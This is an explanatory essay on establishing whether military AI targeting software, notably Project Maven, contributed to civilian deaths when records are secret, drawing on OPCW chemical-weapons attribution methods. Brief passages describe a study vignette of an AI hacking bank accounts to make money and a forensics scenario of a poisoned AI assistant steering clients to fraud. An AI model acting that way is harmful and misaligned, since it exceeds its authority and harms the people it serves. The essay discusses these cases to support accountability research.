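# Establishing whether an AI system contributed to a harm when the records are secret

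## What does it mean for an AI system to have contributed to a harm?

Armies, companies and public agencies use AI systems in decisions that can kill, injure or wrong people. When someone is harmed, the records of what the system did usually belong to the organisation that ran it, which often keeps them secret. Families, journalists, courts and international investigators then have to work out the system's role from other evidence. They also have to decide what they are trying to prove, because "AI was involved" could refer to any of several claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

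On the night of 2–3 February 2024 a US airstrike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. It killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. The strike was part of the US retaliation for an attack on a base in Jordan. US Central Command (CENTCOM 2024), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that its forces had struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria with more than 125 precision munitions. Later that month Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg News (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*) that algorithms from Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, had helped narrow down the targets.

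The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake, and in January 2025 it sent his family a short letter of condolence. A year later, the monitoring group Airwars and the British newspaper The Independent connected the two admissions and asked whether AI had caused the mistake. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

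Airwars treats the two answers as an apparent contradiction. Both can be true if the first describes only what the investigators' file contains, but then the first answer is worth very little. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets. Such a file would contain no indication of AI even if someone had used it.

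### Maven and decision support

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out and label objects in its drone footage using computer vision software. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the programme, explains in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that people watching the footage missed a lot, even when, in one example, five of them watched a screen all day. Google was an early partner but did not renew its contract. The data company Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines drone, satellite, signals and other feeds. The latest public figure Manson knew of was about 179 feeds. An officer can click on a dot on the map, take its coordinates and begin targeting.

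Software like Maven is a decision support system, which gathers data and suggests options while a person formally decides. Moore stressed in 2024 that Maven helped find possible targets but did not verify or fire at them, and that a human checked every step. Outsiders' accounts of the newer parts differ. Manson says that Anthropic's language model Claude, by then part of the Maven Smart System, speeds up the steps towards a decision but does not find targets in imagery. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) describes Claude as having a larger role, recommending targets and the type of force to use against them.

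In either account, a person acted between the software's output and the explosion. That person may have relied on the output, ignored it, or already known everything in it.

### Four claims

The weakest claim is *deployment*, meaning that the organisation had the system in service when the harm occurred. The evidence for this is good in the al-Qaim case, because a named official said on the record that US forces in the region had moved Maven from exercises into live operations after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

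*Use* means that somebody ran the system in making the particular decision that led to the harm. Central Command's count of 85 covers its strikes in Iraq and Syria that night, so it very probably includes the strike that killed al-Rawi, whatever the spokesperson could or could not confirm. Moore's statement is weaker evidence, because the figure of 85 appears in Bloomberg's paraphrase, while Moore's quoted words are only that computer vision had been identifying "where there might be threats". Software can help narrow down the targets for a night of bombing without being used on every one, and analysts may not have needed an algorithm to identify a command centre they had watched for years. Use is likely here, but whether that is enough depends on the standard of proof an investigator has to meet.

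An AI system contributed to a harm if, without its output, the harm would not have happened or would have been less likely. No public evidence about al-Rawi's death bears on this question. An investigator would have to know what information the analysts already had about the car, or about whoever they thought was in it, before any software flagged it.

The remaining claim is *error*, meaning that the system's output was wrong given the data it received. A system can contribute to a harm without making an error. Maven might have correctly identified a vehicle that US forces wanted to hit, and al-Rawi might have died because he was standing beside it. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that Central Command also said it found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. Those checks covered people's work, so they don't establish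 whether the software's output was correct.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing the Maven Smart System correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and 30% of the time in snowfall. Published accuracy figures like these are a reason to suspect mistakes somewhere among 85 targets, but they cannot show that one occurred in al-Qaim.

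The Independent combines two acknowledgements when it suggests that al-Rawi is the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted airstrike. The US military admitted the death, and Moore described the AI, but nobody in the US military has connected the two.

An earlier strike has the opposite pattern. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Manson's book to describe the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm labourers and tore the right arm off a third man, Barakat. If the account is right, the case that Maven contributed is strong, because nobody else had seen the vehicle, though someone might have noticed it a minute later. The case that Maven made an error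 is much weaker. If the software only marked a vehicle, it was correct, and the mistake was taking the men inside for fighters. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, seven years after the raid.

### But-for causation and its trouble

The usual legal test for contribution is the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would still have happened without the suspected cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) notes that establishing liability requires the defendant to be a but-for cause of the injury. Barisha passes the test fairly easily, but other cases do not. The difficulty arises when an outcome has more causes than were needed to produce it, which philosophers call overdetermination.

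Suppose human analysts put a warehouse on a target list on Monday. On Tuesday the software, working from the same drone footage, recommends the warehouse again. On Wednesday an officer approves the strike, and it kills a passer-by. The strike would have gone ahead on either recommendation alone. Under a strict but-for test, neither the analysts nor the software caused the death, although between them they plainly got the warehouse bombed.

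A better test is whether the software made the harm more likely. Say the officer approves six in ten of the targets that only analysts have listed, and nine in ten of those that the software has also recommended. The software's recommendation then raised the chance of a strike from 60% to 90%, so it counts as a contribution even though analysts had already listed the target. If the officer approves everything on the analysts' list, the software added nothing, at least to the decision to strike. Formal measures of causal effect build on comparisons like this.

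The harm also has to be described precisely. If a warehouse was going to be hit anyway, but the software's recommendation moved the strike from Friday to Wednesday and harmed a passer-by who was there only on Wednesday, then the software made a difference to the passer-by but not to the warehouse. An investigator who asks only "would they have bombed this target without AI?" can get a truthful yes and miss that contribution. This matters in practice for Maven because its users praise its speed. Moore told Bloomberg that speed was the benefit of algorithms.

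Intuition is a poor substitute for the test, because people seem to assign cause partly by who chose the means. Carro and Lagnado gave 50 people a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 80 as a cause and the user at 42. In one version of a second experiment, the user ordered the hacking, and participants rated the AI at 62 and the user at 82, although they saw no significant difference in how far the loss depended on each. The same may apply to targeting, where an officer formally makes the choice, though this is a guess because the stories were about banks. If it does, juries and the public may attribute a death to the officer even when it would not have happened without the software's output.

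### Classified, proprietary, or never made

A missing record can be missing for different reasons, and each calls for its own remedy.

Information about an AI system's role in a harm may be classified. According to Shabibi, the number of US strikes that Maven has aided since it reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017 remains classified. In a case like that, the information exists, or someone with clearance could compile it. Outsiders need it to be declassified, or they need a judge, legislator or inspector whom the state will allow to read the file.

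The secret may belong to a company. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that AI providers have no standard mechanism for disclosing evidence after an incident, so investigators depend on their cooperation. The remedies are court orders and statutory duties to disclose, with protection for trade secrets and personal data. One case can involve both government and commercial secrecy. Maven is a classified programme that runs on commercial products, and a right to see the strike file does not include a right to see how Palantir's software or Anthropic's model works.

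It is also possible that nobody made the record. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, concludes from Central Command's "no way of knowing" that the military is not keeping a record of its targeting assessments and cannot trace where the intelligence behind a strike came from. That is a fair reading, but the records may exist without linking the software's output to a particular strike, or an agency that the spokesperson never asked may hold them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, acknowledged in 2025 that it puts a standard disclosure on intelligence products made with AI. The disclosure would help an investigator only if the strike file included the labelled product.

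A subpoena or leak cannot produce a record that nobody made, so a duty to record has to be in place before the harm occurs. Several US senators proposed such duties in May and June 2026. Just Security's review of the bills found that Senator Mark Kelly's would require the military to retain records relating to targeting decisions, and that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI. It found little guidance in any of the bills on what information a record must contain for someone to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision.

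The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, as it stood in July 2026, would also set up a repository of military AI failures. The al-Qaim strike might never be included, because the military says nothing failed.

### What different kinds of access allow

When records exist, what an investigator can conclude depends on which ones they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can access, and apply each type to the same hypothetical incident. In it, a financial firm deploys an AI assistant from an outside provider. The assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks, then triggers an unauthorised transaction.

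The provider has white-box access. It holds the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour), the training data and the record of how the model was built. It can trace the steering to poisoned examples in the training data and report that with high confidence, though the tracing techniques are approximate and hard to explain to a court.

The firm has grey-box access: logs, prompts, settings, the documents the assistant could look up, and traces of the actions it took. The firm can use these to rebuild the sequence of events and rule out some explanations. It finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the safety checks ran as configured. It cannot look inside the model, so it has medium confidence in its finding.

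An outside regulator starts with black-box access, meaning it can see only the model's inputs, outputs and outward behaviour. It can probe a stand-in model and show a pattern of harmful behaviour, but it cannot tell whether the fault lay in the original model or in the information that model was given. It then learns that the provider has already updated the model, and it reaches its conclusion with low confidence. Nobody has yet tried the proposed framework across a body of real investigations.

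This ranking from white-box to black-box suits the question Dehghantanha and Homayoun mostly ask, which is why a system behaved as it did. That question is close to the claim of error. The ranking changes for the claims of use and contribution. A complete copy of Maven's weights would not show whether anyone ran Maven on the street in al-Qaim, but a grey-box record of what the software put on an officer's screen, and when, could quickly settle whether it was used and provide much of the evidence needed to establish contribution.

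Al-Rawi's family has less than black-box access, which would let them enter inputs and read the system's outputs, as a regulator can with a chatbot. They have only a burnt car, a condolence letter and a spokesperson's statements.

### The order in which the evidence decays

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most perishable evidence first, starting with working memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, from the fastest to vanish to the slowest:

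1. The memory of the AI chips, which may be overwritten within a single request.
2. The assembled context, meaning everything the model had in front of it when it produced its output. Unless somebody logs it, it usually disappears with the request.
3. Network traffic and calls to other software in transit, which only a recorder already running can catch.
4. The working memory of the host computer.
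5. Logs of requests and responses. These are easy to recover if they exist, and often they do not.
6. The store of documents or data that the system consults, which changes as people add and remove items.
7. Saved traces of an AI agent's actions, and its accumulated memory.
8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the history of how the developers built the model.

The evidence at the top of the list is gone before an outsider knows there is something to investigate. The evidence at the bottom lasts for years and is often the best evidence of why a model went wrong, but it usually stays with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion, because the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to reach. The evidence that helps show whether a system was used and contributed to the harm is higher on the list, in the assembled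 context and the logs. For these, the harmed party depends on the military or company having chosen to keep them.

Even the durable layers can mislead an investigator if the model has changed since the harm. In the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, Manson says, the American targeting cell had contractors retrain its algorithms overnight. An investigator who obtained Maven's weights a week after a strike in that period might have been examining different software from the version running at the time. The delay can be much longer than a week. Airwars and The Independent published Central Command's answers about the al-Qaim strike two years after it happened. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want attestation, a verifiable and timestamped statement of which version ran, with which settings and data. Without it, a test of the current model doesn't establish how the earlier version behaved.

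## How did chemical weapons investigators name perpetrators without their records, and would it work for AI?

Al-Rawi's family are in a position many Syrians would recognise. During Syria's civil war, the government denied gassing its opponents and would not open its files. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, named the perpetrators of several attacks anyway. Each finding was an attribution, meaning a reasoned conclusion about who or what caused an event, stated to a named standard of proof. Outsiders might be able to do something similar for secret software, depending on how far the investigators' methods apply to it.

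### The investigating bodies

The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria, but its mandate did not include identifying who was responsible. The mission often worked from a distance. When it examined alleged chlorine attacks in Idlib province in the spring of 2015, its staff could not reach the sites soon afterwards or take their own samples, so they relied on interviews and material the interviewees supplied. The Trench's *Investigation of alleged chlorine attacks in the Idlib Governorate (Syria)* quotes their conclusion that no single source carried particularly strong weight, but that the evidence as a whole pointed to the likely use of a toxic chemical.

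In August 2015, the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together, to name the perpetrators. It attributed six attacks, four to the Syrian government and two to Islamic State. The mechanism closed after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of its mandate in October and November 2017.

In June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 at their own conference, where no country has a veto, to have OPCW staff identify the perpetrators in cases the mechanism had not settled. The Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. From the veto until then, no international body was responsible for identifying who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria.

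### Kafr Zeita, step by step

On the evening of 1 October 2016, a yellow gas cylinder landed near some caves outside Kafr Zeita, an opposition-held town in Hama province, about 300 metres from an underground hospital. More than five years later, the Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used the cylinder as a weapon (OPCW, 2022). The team took over in March 2024. In January 2026 it concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder and that the chlorine inside had injured 35 named people (OPCW, 2026). The team had reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and had hired nine outside experts, none of whom had worked on the incident before.

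The investigators started by listing rival explanations. An aircraft might have dropped the cylinder, or someone might have fired it from the ground. Syria's government had long claimed that its opponents faked such attacks, so they also considered two kinds of staging. In one, opposition fighters released a real chemical and planted a cylinder left over from an earlier attack. In the other, they planted an empty commercial cylinder and filmed people pretending to be ill.

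#### The chemistry

The cylinder had been in the OPCW's keeping since April 2017. The team took 12 samples from it in October 2024, eight years after the attack, and they still held usable evidence:

- **Rust.** Rust from the cylinder's neck contained about seven times as much chloride as rust from its body. Inland, rust normally contains almost none.
- **Paint.** The team commissioned research to find a chemical that chlorine leaves behind in this type of paint. Laboratories found 21 times as much of it at the base of the neck as on the body, which suggests that the gas came out of the top.
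- **Brass.** The broken valve looked red-brown in photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack. A forensic laboratory reproduced the colour by exposing brass to chlorine gas for 30 minutes, which strips out the zinc and leaves copper. Bleach turned the brass black-green, and hydrochloric acid browned it only slightly.

The brass also showed roughly when the cylinder had released its gas. After a later attack, in Saraqib, the red-brown surface on a similar valve had corroded over within 14 days. The Kafr Zeita cylinder must therefore have released its gas recently, and the team knew of no other chlorine cylinder attack nearby at the right time, which ruled out a cylinder left over from another attack. The team reasoned that faking the whole pattern on an empty cylinder would have taken skilled chemists working with several substances.

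#### The fall

An expert on impacts simulated the damage to the cylinder's nose and found that it had hit the ground at about 120 metres per second. No building or cliff nearby was high enough for a falling cylinder to reach that speed. A second expert ran more than 40,000 simulated drops to find which helicopter heights and speeds would produce the same impact. A helicopter moving at 10 metres per second would have to release the cylinder from about 800 metres up, and one moving at 70 metres per second from about 550 metres.

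A reader can check these figures with the school formula for a falling object, v² = u² + 2gh, where v is the final speed, u the starting speed, h the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. For both flights, the formula gives about 125 metres per second, ignoring air resistance, which is close to the speed needed to cause the damage.

An aeroplane could also have dropped the cylinder, but only by flying very low and slowly along a line that did not fit the flight paths witnesses described. Twenty witnesses said they had seen or heard a helicopter. The metal straps around the cylinder were too weak to hold it reliably on the outside of an aircraft, so a crew had probably pushed it out of a cargo bay. Given the cylinder's size and weight, the team concluded that the helicopter was an Mi-8/17, a common Russian-designed transport.

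#### The airbase and the unit

Thirteen airbases lay within range. Opposition groups, which flew no crewed aircraft, held six of them. The team also excluded Aleppo's airport as too close to the front line and too far from Kafr Zeita. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17s at four of the remaining six. Witnesses, including at least five spotters (people who watched for aircraft and warned others), pointed to Hama airbase.

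This part of the argument is weaker than the chemistry. Both Syria and Russia flew Mi-8/17s, and between them they controlled the airspace over the town. The team attributed the flight to Syria partly because it had no information that anyone else had operated the helicopter. It also relied on its earlier findings that helicopters working for the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian army unit, had dropped cylinders of the same design in three other places. That pattern is useful evidence, but an error in one of the earlier findings would carry over into the new one.

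The design is also evidence that the attack wasn't faked. Kafr Zeita was the first known attack to use a cylinder in a metal cradle with three fins, a design the Syrian military later used repeatedly. Anyone faking an attack in 2016 would probably have copied a weapon the military was already known for, because outsiders couldn't have guessed which one it would adopt next.

#### The casualties

The team identified 62 people with symptoms, of whom 35 received hospital treatment and none died. To limit bias, it gave two toxicologists anonymised accounts from 28 people. The toxicologists found that the symptoms fitted an irritant gas such as chlorine, though other gases can cause the same symptoms.

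The report leaves at least one discrepancy in the witness evidence unexplained. At least 14 people described a yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but the sun set at 18:16 that day and the team puts the attack between 19:00 and 19:40. The witnesses might have misremembered after eight years, and the physical evidence does not depend on this detail.

#### The order

The team learned that Syria's high command had given commanders in the field the authority to use chlorine, and it named the unit that controlled the helicopter. It could not establish who ordered this attack.

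The report had listed the stamps on the cylinder, including the symbol for chlorine and the name of a Chinese manufacturer, and had treated them as one sign of what was inside. Two months after publication, the OPCW (2026) also issued a correction stating that the markings were there for description only and did not indicate the cylinder's origin or content, because such cylinders have many uses. The finding still stands because the laboratories had detected chlorine independently.

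### Matching sarin to a stockpile

Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, so finding it does little to identify who used it. Finding sarin, a nerve agent, can help much more. In its first report (OPCW, 2020), the team examined three attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, a town near Kafr Zeita. It found that a Syrian warplane had dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on the hospital on 25 March.

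Syria's military made sarin by mixing an ingredient called DF with two other chemicals inside the bomb, shortly before loading it onto an aircraft. The way a producer makes DF affects which impurities end up in the sarin. Investigators can compare these impurities much as they compare the marks a gun leaves on bullets, although the match is less exact.

The OPCW had a reference for the comparison because Syria had declared a chemical stockpile when it joined the treaty in 2013. Three laboratories analysed five samples of DF from that stockpile. One laboratory then made sarin from two of the samples and from its own DF. The chemicals from these experiments correlated strongly with those found at Ltamenah and with those from a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun a few days later. The team knew of nobody else who made sarin this way.

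The investigators also had to show that no one had added the chemicals to old bomb fragments afterwards. Two filling plugs recovered from the 30 March attack were still sealed, and specialists had considerable difficulty opening them. The traces inside matched Syria's process. The shape of the fragments pointed to the M4000, a bomb that only Syria built.

Flight data also showed that on 30 March an Su-22, a type of warplane that only Syria's air force flew in that area, left Shayrat airbase at 5:36 and was back by 6:03. The team judged this consistent with a strike at around six.

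Outsiders cannot check the chemistry in full, because the OPCW put the detailed analysis in a classified annex open only to its member states. OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), by a group of scientific advisers, explains that chemical profiling can help show how someone made a substance and whether samples from different attacks are related. It also warns that incidents are rare, reference data are scarce, and secrecy restricts sharing, and it treats profiling as one element of a wider investigation. A match with Syria's stockpile suggests where the sarin came from, but investigators needed the bomb fragments and flight data to connect it to an aircraft.

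The phrase "without records" needs some qualification, because the team had no orders or logs from the Syrian government but did have samples of the weapon.

### "Reasonable grounds to believe"

The team needed a standard of proof that it could meet without a court's powers. It adopted "reasonable grounds", which is common in international fact-finding. The OPCW defines this as having enough reliable information, consistent with the investigators' other information, for "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that someone was involved. Judges at the International Criminal Court apply a similarly worded standard when they decide whether to issue an arrest warrant. A conviction requires much stronger proof.

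The team makes findings of fact and passes its files to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors. It does not decide guilt or whether a state has broken the treaty.

In both reports, the team stresses that its conclusions rest on all the evidence combined. The team gave no numbers, but a simple calculation shows why combined evidence is much stronger when the sources are independent. Suppose an investigator initially thinks an attack is as likely to be staged as real, then finds five pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the attack was real as if it was staged. If the five are independent, the odds that the attack was real become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1. If they are five witnesses repeating the same radio warning, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds are only 2 to 1.

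### How many attacks, and how long it took

By June 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons in 39 incidents. The Joint Investigative Mechanism had attributed six of them, which left 33 for the new team. The team put nine of those on a provisional list. It has reported on six of the nine, and on Kafr Zeita, which it added later.

| Attack | Chemical | Finding | Published | Years from attack |
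|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin, chlorine, sarin | Syrian air force | April 2020 | 3.0 |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2021 | 3.2 |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2023 | 4.8 |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | February 2024 | 8.5 |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2026 | 9.3 |

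Together the two bodies have attributed 13 attacks, about a third of those in which the mission had found chemical weapons. The team chose cases partly by how much good evidence already existed, so its success with these is weak evidence of how it would have done with the rest.

Most of the delay came before the team started. It spent about nine months on Ltamenah and less than two years on Kafr Zeita. Kafr Zeita took nine years in total because the mission had to report first and the team then handled other cases first.

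### The objections from Syria and Russia

Syria refused to recognise the team, and some other member states took the same position. Russia argued that the 2018 vote went beyond the treaty and took over a role that belonged to the Security Council. The OPCW replies that the treaty lets the conference of members decide any matter within the treaty's scope, and obliges the OPCW's staff to carry out those decisions. It adds that the team only establishes facts and leaves states and courts to judge what follows. This is a reasonable legal answer, but it did not persuade the governments whose cooperation the team needed, and the team could not compel anyone to cooperate.

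Both countries also criticized the evidence because investigators had not visited the sites and much of the material had passed through people who opposed the government. Syria had little standing to complain about the lack of visits, since it had refused the team entry, but the investigators were still missing any evidence they could have collected only at the sites.

The team has a better reply on how it handled the evidence. Investigators need a chain of custody, a record of who held an item, to show that nobody altered it. For one Ltamenah fragment, the team had to reconstruct nearly 11 months of this record from dated videos, location checks and interviews. It set another fragment aside, partly because it could not reconstruct that fragment's history. In the Kafr Zeita case, the team could not authenticate recordings that supposedly captured the pilot talking to Hama airbase, which would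 have been the most dramatic evidence.

The team also declined to draw any inference from Syria's refusal to cooperate. It gave up the argument that an innocent government would have had good reason to produce its flight logs, but nobody could say its findings depended on that refusal.

### What the archives have shown since Assad fell

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, fled in December 2024, and the new government promised the OPCW full access. This was a rare chance to check attributions against the records investigators had lacked.

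Some later evidence supports the investigators. By January 2016 the OPCW had confirmed that Syria had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had *declared*, and Syria said it had converted another 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and used them. If Syria had told the truth, its air force should have had no sarin bombs to drop on Ltamenah in 2017. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reported that the OPCW and the new authorities had found a cache of undeclared weapons from the Assad era that year. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the OPCW later confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs by Syria. These discoveries show that the old government hid weapons, which removes one reason to doubt the Ltamenah finding, but they do not show who dropped a particular bomb.

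The Kafr Zeita investigation provides a more direct test. In September 2025 Syria's new government gave the team flight records for Hama airbase on the day of the attack, but the records list no Mi-8/17 taking off at the right time. Experts told the team that leaving a chemical mission out of the official records would fit Syria's secrecy practices.

That is plausible, but the flight's absence from the records is still relevant. Suppose the other evidence makes it 90% likely that the helicopter came from Hama, and that the Syrian military left four out of five such missions out of its records. The missing entry should then lower the probability to about 88%. If the military left out only one mission in five, the probability would fall to about 64%. The size of the effect depends on how often the military left such flights out, and the team gives no figure for that.

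The team also obtained more helpful primary documents, which were consistent with its view that the air force had assigned several of the Hama helicopters to the Tiger Forces.

Syria has given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on its old chemical weapons programme, the Syrian state news agency reported (Jeles 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). The agency's Turkish service attributed the figure to Nidal Shikhani, who heads a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks (Knesawi 2026, *Suriye, Devrik Rejimin Kimyasal Programına İlişkin 100 Bin Belgeyi OPCW'ye Sundu*). If the documents include orders or loading records for individual attacks, they could provide a much larger test, confirming or correcting findings that investigators made years earlier.

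So far, the archives have neither overturned an attribution nor fully proved one. The flight records also show that an official file can leave out what an investigator is looking for. The same problem can arise in AI cases, as when US civilian harm assessments don't examine the technology behind a strike.

### Would it work for AI?

The main difficulty is that software leaves no residue at the scene. Chlorine changed the rust, the paint and the brass at Kafr Zeita, and each change was far more likely if the attack was real than if someone had faked it. But a bomb makes the same crater whether Maven suggested the target or an analyst found it. The crater therefore multiplies the odds in the calculation above by one, and investigators cannot use it to establish whether Maven was involved.

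Elimination has the same problem. The team could rule out explanations because helicopters have a top speed and airbases have known locations. For an airstrike, the rival explanations might be that analysts found the target unaided, that software flagged it and analysts agreed, or that it came from an old database that nobody had checked. All of these happen on screens inside a building, so a spotter outside cannot tell which one occurred.

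The Syrian investigations also did not trace the attacks back to the stage where AI would be used. They identified the weapon, the aircraft and often the unit, but at both Ltamenah and Kafr Zeita they could not establish the chain of command behind the specific order. An AI system that suggests targets does so before anyone gives the order. Nothing in the team's 15,600 files suggests that investigators would have found out if the Syrian general who chose Kafr Zeita had used targeting software.

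The law also makes an AI investigator's task harder. Using a chemical weapon is illegal in itself, so once the team had shown who used one, it had shown most of what mattered. No treaty bans software that suggests targets, so showing that an army used it doesn't prove wrongdoing. Investigators would usually also have to show that the software contributed to the harm or produced an error, which is harder to establish. They also have no treaty that obliges states to help them and no network of laboratories ready to do the tests.

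For AI, the nearest equivalent to the reference sample of Syria's DF would be a copy of the software version that ran on the day, with its settings. No military has a duty to declare one to an international body. Evidence can also disappear much sooner, because a model's input can be lost as soon as it has produced its output, whereas the cylinder still gave useful results after eight years in storage.

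The chemical weapons investigators' discipline does carry over to AI. An investigator of an AI-related death can start by writing down the rival explanations, including those that clear the software, and then look for evidence that is more likely under one than another. They can count each source only once, set aside material with no clear history, and publish their standard of proof. They can also split the work, as the OPCW did. One finding would cover who carried out the strike and whom it harmed, and a later one would cover the AI's role, so that uncertainty about the software does not delay the first.

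In the al-Qaim case, the public evidence easily meets the "reasonable grounds" standard for finding that the AI system was deployed. The evidence that it was used in the strike that killed al-Rawi rests mainly on one official's statement, and investigators who followed the OPCW team's practice would want a separate source, such as an analyst's testimony, before making a finding. To judge whether the system contributed, investigators would need to learn what the analysts already knew, and the methods used in Syria give outsiders no way to find that out.

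### Should there be a standing AI investigator?

Most proposals for a permanent body have been based on models other than the chemical weapons investigations. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, inspired by the US agency that investigates plane crashes. That agency has permanent staff, can demand evidence, and works to find causes and prevent repeats. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, proposed an international consortium to attribute cyberattacks, run by independent experts without states taking part. Cyberattacks are a closer match for AI than chlorine attacks are, because the evidence is digital and the suspects are often governments.

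The best argument for a permanent investigator is speed. No international body was responsible for attributing chemical attacks in Syria between late 2017 and mid-2019, and the evidence survived mainly because steel and paint last. An AI system's shortest-lived data would disappear before anyone could set up a new commission, but a permanent investigator could at least demand on the day of an incident that records be preserved. It would also learn from one case to the next, as the OPCW team did when it recognised the same cradle and fins in several attacks. A single family or newspaper rarely sees enough cases to notice that the same software keeps making the same kind of mistake.

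The main argument against creating such a body for AI is that it might achieve very little without the power to demand records. The OPCW team could work around Syria's refusal because it had physical evidence, which an AI investigator usually would not have. Governments might then use the investigator's reports to deflect blame. If the military had let the investigator see nothing, a finding of "no evidence that AI contributed" could do more harm than no finding.

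A national body could be stronger, with security-cleared staff and the right to demand files, but it would depend on the government it was investigating. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major hacks but did not give it the power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies.

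An international body would be harder for one government to shut down, especially if its mandate came from a forum where no country has a veto, as the OPCW team's did. But the countries most advanced in military AI would have to agree to let it in, and they have the most to hide. Without their agreement, it could establish who carried out an attack and gather evidence that an AI system was in service. It would need insiders, a court order, or some way to check secret records without publishing them to show that the system was used in the attack or contributed to the harm.

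A national investigator with access to classified files therefore looks more likely to answer the questions specific to AI, provided the law protects its staff from dismissal and requires it to publish what it asked for and what it received. Publishing this would take little effort, and it would let readers tell whether the investigator had seen logs showing that the system was not used or had not been shown any logs.

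## What can open-source investigators show about an AI's role?

No permanent body investigates AI's role in harms yet, so journalists and monitoring groups do most of this work. They use open-source investigation, which relies on material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as video, satellite images, public records and witness interviews. These methods are good at establishing that an attack happened and whom it hurt. They are much worse at identifying what software the attacker used, although a few can provide partial evidence.

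### Places, dates and satellite images

Geolocation means working out where someone took a picture or video. An investigator with a phone video of a burning building lists the fixed features in the footage, such as a minaret, a bend in the road and a row of pylons, then searches satellite images for the one spot from which they all line up.

Shadows can help show when the video was filmed. The tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon equals an object's height divided by the length of its shadow, so if a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, the sun is at 45 degrees. At a known place on a known date, the sun reaches that angle at most twice, and the direction of the shadow shows whether it was morning or afternoon. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, can expose old footage presented as new. Giancarlo Fiorella, of the investigative group Bellingcat, argues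 in the *Journal of Intelligence, Conflict, and Warfare* that these methods remain valid now that anyone can generate a realistic video, but that investigators must do more work and gather more evidence before they publish.

A series of satellite images narrows down when a building collapsed. Older images can show what the building used to be. Suppose they show that a barracks became a clinic five years before a strike. A target list that still had it as a barracks was out of date, which is strong evidence that somebody made a mistake. It isn't evidence that the software made an error, because a system working correctly on old data would still report a barracks.

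A firm place and date can show that a strike belongs to a group an official has already described. In the al-Qaim case, the night and location tied al-Rawi's death to the strikes that Moore had discussed. Such a match is evidence that AI was used, but it is only as reliable as the official's description of the group, and open-source findings like these don't reveal who or what chose the target.

### Fragments, contracts and officials

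Investigators identify munitions by comparing fragments in photographs with known weapons. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) recommends databases such as the Open Source Munitions Portal for tracing who supplied the arms in a conflict. This can narrow down who carried out an attack, but it usually doesn't support any of the four claims about AI.

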